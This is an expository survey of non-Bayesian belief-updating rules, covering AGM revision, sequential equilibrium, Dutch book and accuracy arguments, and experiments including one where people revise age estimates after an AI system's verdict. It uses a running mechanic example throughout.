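An agent of this kind satisfies a condition named after Kenneth Arrow. If a smaller event still contains some of the states she considered possible given a larger one, she must consider exactly those states possible given the smaller event. The hypothesis tester with a threshold of zero violates this condition too, because she drops the thin edge when she learns that the coin missed the thick one. She therefore differs from the conditional probability system in which states she considers possible, regardless of the size of her probabilities.

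Basu (2018), in *Bayesian updating rules and AGM belief revision*, treats updating as choosing a posterior from an admissible set, with the prior as a reference point, and uses the AGM theory to determine which states the posterior may allow. He calls a rule lexicographic if a lexicographic probability system generates its posteriors. A rule is lexicographic exactly when it is Bayesian, consistent with AGM and weakly path independent. Some condition like path independence is necessary because the AGM theory restricts only which states remain possible. An agent could satisfy AGM and still change the odds between two improbable states for no reason when a third is ruled out.

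Basu also shows that some lexicographic rules do not select the posterior closest to the prior under any metric, though all rules in a subclass he calls support-dependent do. Suppose a rule tells a mechanic who was certain of one part what to suspect once that part is ruled out. It sends a mechanic who was certain of the battery to the starter, one who was certain of the starter to the pump, and one who was certain of the pump to the battery. Each mechanic has a valid ordered list. But a metric that produced these choices would have to place the battery closer to the starter than to the pump, the starter closer to the pump than to the battery, and the pump closer to the battery than to the starter, which is impossible because a metric is symmetric. Inertial updating can still cover every conditional probability system, including this one, because it gives each prior its own distance.

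For agents with a set of priors, Ma and Zhao (2024) show in *Logic-based updating* that a rule is consistent with AGM exactly when an agent who has priors that were already certain of the event keeps only those priors. Suppose the mechanic considers both (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0, 0.50, 0.50), and the battery passes its test. To be consistent with AGM, she must keep only the prior that had ruled out the battery, and give the starter 0.50. Updating every prior by Bayes' rule isn't consistent with AGM, because it would leave her with anything from 0.50 to 0.875 for the starter. Maximum likelihood updating, which keeps the priors that gave the news the highest probability, is consistent with AGM.

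### Why games need beliefs about impossible events

A market for used cars shows how beliefs about a null event can sustain an equilibrium. Suppose a car is worth 10 if it is sound and 4 if it is faulty, half of all cars are sound, and buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth. Any seller can buy a certificate for 1, although it proves nothing. If all sellers buy one, certified cars sell for 7, and seeing a car without a certificate is a null event for buyers.

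The buyer's beliefs about an uncertified car still determine whether sellers have any reason to buy certificates. If she thought the car faulty, she would pay only 4, and no seller would lose 3 to save the 1 that a certificate costs. If she thought the owner had forgotten to get a certificate, she would pay 7, and every seller would stop buying them. The equilibrium survives only if she would give an uncertified car a probability of at most 1/3 of being sound.

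Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard solution for such games, requires players to follow Bayes' rule where it applies and allows any belief where it doesn't. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter solution, sequential equilibrium. They suggested that a player whose beliefs about the game prove wrong should move to her second most likely hypothesis and, if that fails too, to her third. Formally, her beliefs must be the limit of Bayesian beliefs under which every move has some small probability.

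Suppose the coin's two edges have a total probability of ε, divided 7 to 1, and its two spots have a total of ε². On learning "thin edge or marked spot", a Bayesian gives the thin edge a probability of 1/(1 + 8ε). This is 0.56 if ε is 0.1, 0.93 if it is 0.01 and 0.99 if it is 0.001, so in the limit she is certain of the thin edge. Her beliefs satisfy the chain rule at every step, and so does their limit. Roger Myerson proved that beliefs are limits of this kind exactly when they form a conditional probability system, which is much easier to check. Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* connects sequential equilibrium to belief revision theory.

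Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) applies these systems to games in which players send reports to a mediator. An ordinary equilibrium requires only that, at the start of the game, no player expects to gain by manipulating his reports or actions. Conditional probability systems let Myerson require this at every point in the game, even after an event that had probability zero.

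Whether an equilibrium holds can depend on whether the buyer uses a conditional probability system or hypothesis testing. Suppose her main theory, with a weight of 1/2, is that all sellers buy certificates. Her next theory, with a weight of 1/3, is that 99% of uncertified cars are faulty. Her last, with a weight of 1/6, is that owners forget certificates at random, so half of uncertified cars are sound. Suppose also that 80% of sound cars and 10% of faulty ones come with a full service record. A certified car with a full record sells for 9.33.

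Now a seller with a full record leaves out the certificate. A buyer with a conditional probability system keeps the theory that most uncertified cars are faulty, because it allows for a service record. She raises the probability that the car is sound from 0.01 to 0.07 and pays 4.45, so the seller does better to buy the certificate. A hypothesis tester compares 1/3 × 0.107 = 0.036 with 1/6 × 0.45 = 0.075 and switches to the theory that owners forget. She pays 9.33, the same as for a certified car, so every seller with a full record will save the cost of the certificate and the equilibrium fails. Dominiak and Lee developed a solution concept for signalling games in which players are hypothesis testers with a threshold of zero.

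## Which rules people follow in experiments

Most experiments on belief updating can't show how buyers would react to a car without a certificate. *Inertial Updating with General Information* points out that experimenters usually tell participants exactly how the information arises. These experiments therefore measure how far people stray from a known Bayesian answer. The models of minimal change, changing priors and distrust concern people who don't fully understand the source of their information, or who have more than one theory about it. A few experiments have recreated those conditions.

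### Advice from an AI system

Kovach and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise inertial updating, tested it in their experiment with photographs of faces. Participants estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21, both before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Their bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, equally likely to come from before or after the verdict, and the scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities, so nobody gained by holding back at first. The participants gave 60,252 usable pairs of answers. The system was right about 76% of the photographs, while 62% of the participants' first answers were on the right side of 50%.

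People who were almost certain hardly moved when the system agreed with them, but moved a lot when it disagreed. The average rose from 0.025 to 0.318 at the bottom of the scale, and fell from 0.976 to 0.776 among those at 90% or above who saw "More likely Under 21". People in the middle moved less, with those between 40% and 50% rising by only about 0.08 after "More likely Over 21". Bayes' rule predicts the reverse for a signal with fixed likelihoods, because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near 0.5.

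Kovach and colleagues tested four properties suggested by these patterns:

- **Consistency:** beliefs that move should move toward the recommendation.
- **Monotonicity:** a higher prior should lead to a higher posterior.
- **Reactionary updating:** the move should be larger the more the recommendation contradicts the prior.
- **Threshold updating:** beyond some point, agreement should no longer change anything.

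The averages passed all four tests, even when Kovach and colleagues split the data by age, gender, ability or the difficulty of the photograph. The tests of the first three properties are lenient, because a participant fails only if there is significant evidence of a violation. Even someone who never changed an answer would pass. At least 97% of participants passed each of these tests, but fewer than half passed the threshold test, which requires positive evidence.

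Kovach and colleagues then fitted three models. The first, Grether's rule with an added bias toward "over 21", treats the verdict as a signal with the system's actual success rates. The contraction rule mixes the prior with a fixed belief, and weighted inertial updating mixes it with the nearest permitted belief. They also tried a looser inertial model that lets people read "more likely" as a stronger claim, and on average people seemed to read "More likely Over 21" as "at least 68% likely". The estimated parameters imply the following posteriors.

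| Probability of "over 21" | From 0.025, told "Over 21" | From 0.45, told "Over 21" | From 0.976, told "Under 21" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average | 0.32 | about 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Bayes' rule, actual success rates | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Grether's rule with a bias | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Contraction rule | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Weighted inertial updating | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Looser inertial updating | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

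To compare the models formally, they estimated each on 70% of the data and measured its average squared error on the rest. They also calculated its completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures, and its restrictiveness, which is higher if the model fits randomly generated data badly. A good fit to the real data is stronger evidence for a restrictive model than for one that would also fit random data.

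| Model | Free parameters | Error on new data | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Error when fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grether's rule with a bias | 3 | 0.0402 | 42% | 4% | 0.0256 |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 0.0336 | 91% | 2% | 0.0159 |
| Weighted inertial updating | 1 | 0.0336 | 91% | 57% | 0.0221 |
| Looser inertial updating | 3 | 0.0330 | 95% | 8% | 0.0158 |

The best evidence for weighted inertial updating in the experiment is that it does as well on the pooled data as a contraction rule with four times as many parameters. It does less well when fitted to one person at a time. It was the most accurate of three models for 28% of participants, compared with 38% for Grether's rule and 35% for the contraction rule.

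The experiment can't show which distance people use, because it has only two states. For anyone who starts with a probability below 0.5 for "over 21", the nearest belief that makes it at least as likely as not is 0.5, whether they use KL divergence or straight-line distance.

The model can also fit the averages well without individuals moving a fixed part of the way each time. The first answer and the verdict were on the same side of 50% in 62.5% of cases. Weighted inertial updating predicts no change in those cases and some change in nearly all the others, yet participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged. So they must have ignored at least four in ten of the verdicts that contradicted them. The 32 people who never changed an answer account for only about a fifth of these ignored verdicts. Kovach and colleagues consider the number of unchanged answers compatible with the model, but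 they based this on a range calculated from accuracy rates, not on how often the answers and verdicts actually agreed. The rise from 0.025 to 0.318 is probably an average of answers that didn't change and answers that moved much further.

### When participants knew more about the system

Of the 377 participants, 188 received information about the system, including its overall accuracy of 76%. According to the paper's main text, each verdict also came with the system's success rates, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. A screenshot in the appendix instead shows that 73% of the people the system called over 21 were over 21, and so were 20% of those it called under 21. Participants would need Bayes' rule to turn the success rates into a belief about a person's age, but could adopt the screenshot's figures directly.

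The information made little difference. After "More likely Over 21", the point beyond which agreement had no effect was 0.59 with the information and 0.64 without it. After "More likely Under 21", it was about 0.3 in both groups. The mix of types was also similar. Grether's rule described 35% of the informed participants and 30% of the others better than looser inertial updating did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

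One explanation is that people could already guess most of what the informed group was told. When asked afterwards how often the system was right, the uninformed group said 67% on average and the informed group 68%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people treat a source whose reliability they can't guess at all.

Bayes' rule can still account for most of the answers if participants may hold any belief about how the system's errors relate to their own. For example, someone who is sure that a face is young might think the system would call it "Over 21" only if it had noticed something she had missed. But under Bayes' rule, nothing the system says should move a participant who reports a probability of exactly zero, and people often did move far from extreme answers. Some of them may have meant "almost zero", but Grether's rule still fitted worse than the inertial and contraction rules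 when Kovach and colleagues allowed for this.

Two other data sets suggest that the results aren't specific to this task. Agarwal and colleagues found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's probabilities. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed those data and again found larger updates when the advice contradicted an extreme prior. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and people updated similarly in both cases.

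### Choosing between two theories

Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave people two explicit theories about where their data came from. Two robots fill bags A and B differently, each putting six balls in a bag, some purple and the rest orange. A random draw decides which robot's bags are used. In one task, the first robot puts one purple ball in A and three in B, while the second puts five in A and one in B. A computer picks one of the bags at random and draws a ball from it, and the participant judges the chance that the ball came from A. After the ball is drawn, the screen shows the correct Bayesian answer for each robot, so participants only have to decide how to weight the two.

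A purple ball has a probability of 1/3 under the first robot's version and 1/2 under the second's, so a Bayesian who sees one gives the second robot a weight of 0.6. The table shows the answer each rule gives in this task, and how often participants' answers in all tasks came within two percentage points of that rule's.

| Rule | Chance of bag A after purple | Chance of bag A after orange | Share of answers |
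|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.60 | 0.43 | 8% |
| Best-fitting robot only | 0.83 | 0.63 | 33% |
| Worst-fitting robot only | 0.25 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Equal weight to both robots | 0.54 | 0.40 | 18% |

The 300 participants each did seven such tasks. Someone who always adopts the best-fitting robot becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. When participants saw both colours for the same pair of robots, half of their pairs of answers had this flaw, and most of those leaned toward the better-fitting robot. In a follow-up, the robots disagreed only about how strongly a colour favoured a bag, so choosing one couldn't produce the flaw. The flaw appeared in 9% of these cases, compared with 55% when the robots disagreed about which bag a colour favoured, so careless answering can't explain most of it.

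People seem to choose the worst-fitting robot mostly by mistake. Only 3% of answer pairs followed it after both colours. When people did the same task twice and relied on one robot each time, 16% of them switched robots.

People still preferred the best fit in two further studies, with 592 and 586 participants, that changed other parts of the experiment. The preference was as common when participants were not told that the robots were equally likely. The best fit also remained the most common choice when a third robot gave the Bayesian answer, although fewer people chose it.

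These results support one part of Ortoleva's hypothesis testing model, the switch to a single theory. But because the robots were equally likely, the experiment can't show whether people also consider how plausible a theory was beforehand, as the model requires.

The experiment doesn't test the surprise threshold either. Participants had no working theory to give up, and no colour had an overall probability below 1/3. A participant who did start with the second robot in the example as her theory, and switched to the first on seeing an orange ball, would have abandoned a theory under which that colour had a probability of 1/2. She would fit the description of a hypothesis tester only if her threshold were so high that ordinary news counted as a surprise.

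Participants in this task were also in the position of the distrustful agent described by Noor and Yang, except that they knew both experiments and the odds. Even so, only 8% of their answers came close to that agent's. People who merely suspect that a manual is wrong have to think of the alternative themselves, so they seem unlikely to do better.

### Losing faith in someone else

De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, studied doubts about another person's judgment. They asked 323 people, mainly undergraduates at University College London, to judge whether an item was worth 0 or 100, with both values equally likely. One participant saw a coloured ball that indicated the right value 70% of the time, and stated a probability that the item was worth 100. A second participant saw only this statement and gave her own probability.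 She then saw a ball of her own, also right 70% of the time, and revised her probability.

De Filippis and colleagues measured the weight a participant put on her own ball, which is the exponent on the likelihood in Grether's rule and equals 1 for a Bayesian. The median weight was 0.96 when the ball agreed with her first answer and 1.70 when it contradicted it. If her first answer is 0.70 and her ball points to a value of 0, Bayes' rule moves her to 0.50, while a weight of 1.70 moves her to 0.36. In a control version, 36 people saw both balls themselves, and the median weight on a contradicting ball was exactly 1, so the overreaction appeared only when the earlier information came from someone else.

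Doubt about the other person doesn't make this unequal weighting Bayesian. If she thinks he may have misread his ball, her first answer should already allow for that. Given the item's value, her own ball is independent of anything he did, so she should give it the same weight whichever value it supports.

De Filippis and colleagues propose that a participant has several priors about the competence of the person whose report she sees, and uses the one that makes everything she has seen most probable. Suppose he reports a high probability, and she considers two theories, that he always reads his ball correctly and that his reports are random. If her own ball then contradicts his report, what she has seen has a probability of 0.21 under the first theory and 0.25 under the second. She may therefore dismiss his report as worthless and answer 0.30, as her ball alone would justify. If her ball agrees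 with his report, the probabilities are 0.29 and 0.25, so she keeps trusting him and answers 0.84, as a Bayesian would.

This is a change of theory, but on much weaker evidence than Ortoleva or Ba had in mind. The random theory fits only 1.19 times better. Even the theory that he always reads his ball backwards fits only 1.38 times better, well below the factor of 20 that Ba mentions as a standard for strong evidence. A contradicting ball isn't surprising either, since someone whose belief is 0.70 expects one 42% of the time. De Filippis and colleagues say that the change of prior in their data can't be confined to unlikely events. Hypothesis testing could fit their data only with a threshold of about 0.4 or more.

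In another version, with 56 participants, the second person in each pair guessed which ball the first had seen. A Bayesian who is 90% sure that the first person saw the ball for 100 should drop only to 87% after seeing a contradicting ball herself, but participants lowered their answers substantially. In the published article, de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) conclude that selecting a prior by a likelihood-ratio test explains the results, while updating every prior by Bayes' rule and keeping them all does not.

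### Rare signals and circular reactions

To test a surprise threshold, an experimenter would have to give people a working theory and a rival, then vary how improbable the news was without changing how strongly it favoured the rival. None of the experiments described so far does this. Saeed's experiment does vary how rare the signals are, and it found that people update less on rarer ones. That result counts against Grether's rule and fits the behaviour of someone who suspects that the signals are random.

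Hypothesis testers with different thresholds could produce the same result on average, because their beliefs would jump at different points and the average would change gradually. An experimenter could tell such a group from distrustful Bayesians by showing each person a series of increasingly rare signals and looking for a single jump in that person's beliefs.

Testing dynamic coherence, which forbids circular reactions, needs yet another design. Participants would have to say what they would believe after each of several overlapping events, such as "battery or starter", "starter or pump" and "battery or pump", and at least some of them would have to become certain of one fault each time. In the experiments of Kovach and colleagues and of Aina and Schneider, the alternative messages exclude each other (a ball is either purple or orange), so nobody's reactions can form a circle.

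In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested what happens when people learn of a possibility they hadn't foreseen. Under the theory they examined, the old possibilities keep their relative odds when a new one is added, just as the remaining ones do under Bayes' rule when one is ruled out. They found no systematic departure from this. The result suggests that people can add a possibility without replacing their whole prior, but it doesn't show what they do when the new possibility makes their old theory look wrong.

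### Inertia, jumps and differences between people

The experiments give conflicting results on inertia. In the face experiment, people with strong priors ignored information that agreed with them, but in the experiment of De Filippis and colleagues, the median participant gave an agreeing ball nearly its full Bayesian weight. The kind of information may explain the difference. Someone confident that the person pictured is over 21 already accepts the statement "More likely Over 21", whereas a second ball adds evidence to the first. This explanation fits models that treat a statement as a limit on permitted beliefs. However, the informed group in the face experiment had figures that let them work out how strong the evidence was, and they ignored agreeing information too. The instructions in that experiment reminded participants that they didn't have to change their answer, which may have encouraged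 them not to.

Participants in both experiments reacted strongly to contradiction. Those who were sure about a face partly discounted their own judgement when the AI system disagreed, while those who had relied on another person partly discounted that person's judgement. A model with a fixed weight on the prior can describe the reaction in the face experiment. It describes the social learning experiment less easily, because there the same prior and the same ball had different effects depending on whether the prior came from a person or from another ball.

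Averages can hide individual departures from Bayes' rule. In the bag experiment, the average answer was only five percentage points from the Bayesian one, although few individual answers were near it. De Filippis and colleagues found that the median weight on a single ball was exactly 1, but a quarter of the weights were below 0.73 and a quarter above 2.05.

People seem to stick to their own rules. In the bag experiment, 30% of participants relied on a single robot in all seven tasks, 8% always gave the robots equal weight and 2% always followed Bayes' rule. Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were less likely to rely on one robot. In the face experiment, a statistical model that sorted participants into two types classified about a third as following Grether's rule and two thirds as following looser inertial updating.

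Some of the variation is related to people's confidence. In the face experiment, participants who thought the AI system was more accurate gave it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less. A ten-point difference in either rating went with a difference of about 0.03 in the weight, which averaged 0.34. Participants gave these ratings in a survey after the last photograph, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had already behaved. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes a design that avoids this problem by asking participants how confident they are in their prior before they see any signal, and in their new belief afterwards.

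## What departing from Bayes' rule costs and when it helps

An updating rule that takes no account of the decision can still lose the agent a lot in one decision and nothing in another. Suppose the mechanic updates by Euclidean projection after the battery passes its test. She then gives the starter 0.65 and the pump 0.35, where Bayes' rule gives 0.875 and 0.125. A colleague offers her, at a price of 0.75, a ticket that pays 1 if the starter has failed. She refuses because she now values the ticket at 0.65. Given the probabilities she held before the test, it is worth 0.875, so by refusing she gives up an expected gain of 0.125. Before the test she gave a good battery a probability of 0.40, so her expected loss at that point was 0.05.

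She buys the ticket at 0.60 and refuses it at 0.90, as a Bayesian would. She chooses wrongly only at prices between 0.65 and 0.875, where she refuses a ticket that a Bayesian would buy. If fixing the starter and fixing the pump are worth the same, she starts with the starter, and so would a Bayesian. If fixing a broken pump is worth three times as much, she starts with the pump, because she values that repair at 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 and the starter repair at 0.65. By her earlier odds, the pump repair is worth only 0.375 and the starter repair 0.875, so a Bayesian would still start with the starter.

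If the ticket's price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, her average loss after a good result is half the square of the gap between the two beliefs, 0.225²/2, or about 0.025. Halving the gap would cut the average loss to a quarter, so small departures from Bayes' rule cause little loss unless the stakes are high.

All these losses are calculated assuming her prior was right. If the starter is to blame in 70% of cars with a good battery, she saved 0.05 on average by refusing the ticket at 0.75.

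### A loss whatever happens

A bookmaker can use the same gap to make a Dutch book against the mechanic. Before the test, he sells her a ticket on the starter for 0.875, refundable if the battery is flat, and another for 0.09 that pays 0.225 if the battery is good. If the battery is good, he buys back the starter ticket for 0.65. She considers each price fair when she trades.

| Trade | Battery flat | Starter failed | Pump broken |
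|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the starter ticket for 0.875, with the refund | 0 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| Buys the ticket on a good battery for 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Sells the starter ticket for 0.65 after a good result | 0 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Total | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The bookmaker has to know her prior, that a test is coming, and that a good result will move her to 0.65, but he doesn't need to know anything about the car. If she were instead a mechanic who would move to 0.912, as under the power distortion with an exponent of 1.2, the same trades would cost him 0.172 whenever the battery was good. She also has to accept every bet that looks fair at the time. If she knew how she would react to the test, she could refuse the starter ticket.

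Weinstein proves that an agent whose beliefs never rule out a possible sequence of observations is open to a Dutch book if and only if she departs from Bayes' rule somewhere. He also shows that the bookmaker's certain gain can't exceed the probability she initially gave to ever making a non-Bayesian revision, multiplied by the most she could win or lose on bets she makes after one. If that probability is 5% and she can't win or lose more than $100 on those later bets, her certain loss is at most $5.

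This is because, under her prior, every bet she accepts before the revision has an expected value of at least zero, and her later bets matter only if the revision happens. For the mechanic who uses projection, the limit is 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26, and the bookmaker gets 0.09.

Someone who rarely changes her theory therefore loses little to a bookmaker, even if the changes are drastic. When the mechanic with two theories about the car learns that the battery and the starter both work, her probability for the pump falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but she had given this news a probability of only 0.05. A bookmaker who sells her a pump ticket for 0.8, with a refund unless both parts work, and later buys it back for 0.2 can guarantee himself a profit of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. That is a third of what he makes from the mechanic who uses projection, although the belief of the mechanic with two theories moved much further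 from the Bayesian one.

Weinstein suggests that an agent can keep within this limit by setting a budget, without listing in advance everything that might change her mind. When she notices a pattern, she decides which future observations would make her give up her theory, and subtracts their probability under that theory from the budget. Suppose she thinks a coin is fair, but it has alternated between heads and tails eight times. She decides to drop her theory if the next five flips continue the pattern, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, if the coin is fair. If her budget is 5% and she later notices another pattern, she has enough left for a six-flip test, at 1.6%, but not for another five-flip test. The flips that suggested a pattern don't count as evidence for it, so she can't abandon her theory for one invented to fit past data.

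### When more information hurts

A Bayesian never expects free information to leave her worse off, because she can always ignore it. A mechanic who updates by projection can expect to be worse off. Suppose she can pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the pump is broken. Without a battery test she refuses, since she thinks the probability of a broken pump is only 0.05. If the test shows that the battery is good, projection raises this probability to 0.35 and she buys the ticket. By her original probabilities, the ticket is then worth only 0.125, so she overpays by 0.175. A good result has probability 0.40, so taking the free test loses her 0.40 × 0.175 = 0.07 on average.

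Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks which rules avoid this problem for every decision. He uses David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, in which one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. In one of his examples, an agent thinks a good state and a bad state are equally likely. She can stay out and get 0, or she can act, which gains her 20 in the good state and loses her 30 in the bad one. Acting is better on average only if the good state has a probability above 0.6.

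A person who overreacts to a signal can end up worse off than if she had received no information. Suppose the signal should raise her probability for the good state to 0.5625, but she raises it to 0.625 and acts. She then loses 1.875 on average. With high enough stakes, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Underreaction is safer. Suppose her updated belief always lies between her prior and the Bayesian belief. The difference in expected payoff between acting and staying out changes at a constant rate along the line from her prior to the Bayesian belief. So if acting looked worse at her prior but looks better at her updated belief, it must look better still at the Bayesian belief. Whenever she changes her choice, she therefore makes the choice she would have made with the Bayesian belief.

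An agent who underreacts to evidence may do better with less information. Suppose her prior is 0.5 and she always moves halfway from it to the Bayesian belief. A coarse signal leads a Bayesian to 0 or 0.75, and a finer one leads a Bayesian to 0, 0.625 or 0.875 with equal chances. After the middle result of the finer signal, the underreacting agent reaches only 0.5625 and stays out when she should act. After the higher result of the coarse signal, she reaches 0.625, which is enough for her to act.

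| Average payoff | No signal | Coarse signal | Finer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Underreacting agent, judged by Bayesian beliefs | 0 | 5 | 4.58 |
| Underreacting agent, judged by her own beliefs | 0 | 0.83 | 1.46 |

By her own beliefs the finer signal is better, so she would choose it and do worse.

Whitmeyer first considers rules under which the agent's belief depends only on what the Bayesian belief would be. Among these, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and that every improvement in information helps in some decision. If we instead judge the agent's decisions by her own beliefs, the rules that meet both conditions are those that shift and rescale the Bayesian belief in a fixed way, such as moving only halfway to it.

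He then drops the restriction and requires only that a worthless experiment leave the prior unchanged and that the agent interpret a signal the same way whenever its likelihoods are the same. Bayes' rule is still the only one to pass. If he keeps only the condition on worthless experiments, other rules can pass, but he has to construct them specially.

### Accuracy instead of money

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) defends Bayes' rule for someone who cares about having true beliefs and not about bets. The agent knows which pieces of evidence she might receive and plans a belief for each. If the mechanic plans to use Bayes' rule, her expected inaccuracy by the Brier score is 0.40 × 0.219 = 0.088. If she plans to use projection, it is 0.40 × 0.320 = 0.128. A flat battery adds nothing to either figure, because she would then know the fault. Leitgeb and Pettigrew would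 also recommend Bayes' rule here, since they reserve projection for uncertain evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives the argument step by step. Once the battery has passed, the old probabilities of the remaining faults are proportional to the Bayesian ones, so both rank beliefs by expected accuracy in the same order. Under any strictly proper score, the Bayesian belief ranks first.

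The accuracy argument is closely related to the earlier bets, because the Brier score in effect averages over bets at all prices. That makes it a natural standard for judging beliefs when we don't know which decision they will be used for. After a good result, projection adds 0.101 to the mechanic's expected inaccuracy, exactly four times her average loss on a ticket with a random price.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes P. M. Brown's 1976 proof that planning to update by Bayes' rule maximises expected utility in any decision problem, and that in some problems no other plan does as well.

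These arguments need a known list of possible evidence, so they don't apply to a bare statement from a source the agent doesn't understand. They also evaluate the plan by her prior, which may be poor. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out that the standard arguments also assume the agent's plan assigns exactly one belief to each piece of evidence. People in the bag experiment who relied on a different robot when they repeated a task don't fit this assumption.

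*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* replaces expected accuracy with a comparison that doesn't depend on the prior. It adds the inaccuracy of the prior to that of the later belief. If the mechanic started from (0.592, 0.314, 0.094) instead of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), and planned to move to 0.69 and 0.31 after a good result instead of 0.65 and 0.35, her total inaccuracy would be lower whichever part was at fault.

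| Part at fault | Total inaccuracy, original prior and projection | Total inaccuracy, the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.285 | 0.274 |
| Starter | 1.030 | 1.022 |
| Pump | 2.230 | 2.222 |

This is the accuracy version of a Dutch book. Like a Dutch book, it shows that the mechanic's prior and her plan fit together badly, but not which of them she should change.

### Keeping part of Bayes' rule

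An agent who departs from Bayes' rule can keep some of its attractive properties without the others. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, studies rules under which the final belief doesn't depend on whether the agent takes in the evidence all at once or in pieces. Under these rules, the agent transforms her prior, applies Bayes' rule to the result, and then reverses the transformation.

For example, she might take the square root of each prior probability, apply Bayes' rule, square the result, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This amounts to squaring the likelihoods and leaving the prior alone, which is Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = 2. She reaches the same beliefs whether she updates on two signals together or one at a time, because the square of a product is the product of the squares.

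Such an agent gives up what economists call the martingale property, that her prior equals the average of the posteriors she expects. For example, the mechanic has a prior of 0.8 for the starter and a scanner that is right 80% of the time. Her posterior is 0.985 after a reading of "starter" and 0.20 after a reading of "pump". She expects "starter" 68% of the time, so her average posterior is 0.73, whereas a Bayesian's would be 0.80. Cripps proves that a divisible rule with the martingale property must be Bayes' rule. In another version of the paper, Cripps applies divisible rules to an agent who decides how long to keep collecting evidence, and finds that an agent who overreacts collects more of it.

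*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) compares rules that distort Bayesian beliefs in a way that may depend on the prior. It proves that the divisible rules are exactly those under which a persuader can never gain by releasing information in stages. A pump salesman could gain this way from the hypothesis-testing mechanic by giving her the two test results separately, the battery's first, so that she ended up blaming the pump. But Yang and Yang also note, from Whitmeyer's result, that under every divisible rule except Bayes' rule, there is some decision in which more information makes the agent worse off.

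In the economist Alexander Jakobsen's coarse Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule and then rounds the result. She divides the possible beliefs into regions, which are intervals when there are two states (*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, 2021), and adopts one representative belief for each. For instance, a mechanic might treat every probability above 2/3 as 0.85. She would then pay up to 0.85 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, even if its probability was 0.70 and the ticket was worth only that much. She would also refuse a ticket priced at 0.90 that was worth 0.99.

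Some kinds of rounding never make information harmful. Suppose the mechanic is deciding between the starter and the pump and follows Bayes' rule, but keeps both probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. At prices between these limits she trades as a Bayesian would. She refuses a ticket priced at 0.95 whatever she learns, so information can neither mislead nor help her at that price. Whitmeyer calls this extreme-belief aversion and proves that, with two states, the continuous distortions under which more information never hurts are exactly those of this kind.

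Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond's coherent distortions give the same belief whether an agent distorts before or after applying Bayes' rule, which can make her immune to a Dutch book. A mechanic with a power of 0.8 who always bets on her distorted beliefs would pay 0.826 for the starter ticket with the refund before the test. She still values it at 0.826 afterwards, so the bookmaker cannot profit from a change in her valuation. But she must bet on distorted probabilities even when there is no news.

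| Rule | What the agent keeps | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible updating | The same result however the evidence is divided | The martingale property |
| Coarse Bayesian updating | The Bayesian answer, up to rounding | Small pieces of evidence may have no effect |
| Coherent distortion | Consistent plans, if she always bets on distorted beliefs | Her undistorted probabilities as a guide to action |

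All three rules satisfy Homogeneity, the axiom that the distrustful agent of Noor and Yang violates.

### Learning with a wrong model

The arguments for Bayes' rule take the agent's prior and her model of the evidence as given. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study an agent who considers several theories, none of which may be true. After each observation, she moves only part of the way from her old belief to the Bayesian one:

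new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian belief

The formula resembles the looser version of inertial updating, except that γ falls towards zero as observations accumulate, slowly enough that she never stops learning. For example, γ could be 1/n at the nth observation.

Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but a Bayesian considers only two theories, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds of the 75% theory, and each tail cuts them to a third. Heads are twice as common as tails, so she becomes certain of the 75% theory and assigns heads a probability of 0.75.

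The cautious agent takes its steps on the scale of probabilities, where a head and a tail don't balance. The table shows how far one flip would move a Bayesian, for each probability they might currently give the 75% theory.

| Current probability of the 75% theory | Change after a head | Change after a tail | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.175 | −0.263 | +0.029 |
| 0.833 | +0.104 | −0.208 | 0 |
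| 0.95 | +0.033 | −0.086 | −0.007 |

When she is nearly certain, a head can raise her probability only slightly, but a tail can lower it a lot. Since each of her steps is a small fraction of the Bayesian one, these changes average out over many flips, and her belief settles at 5/6, where the average change is zero. Her prediction for heads is then 5/6 × 0.75 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 2/3, which is exactly right.

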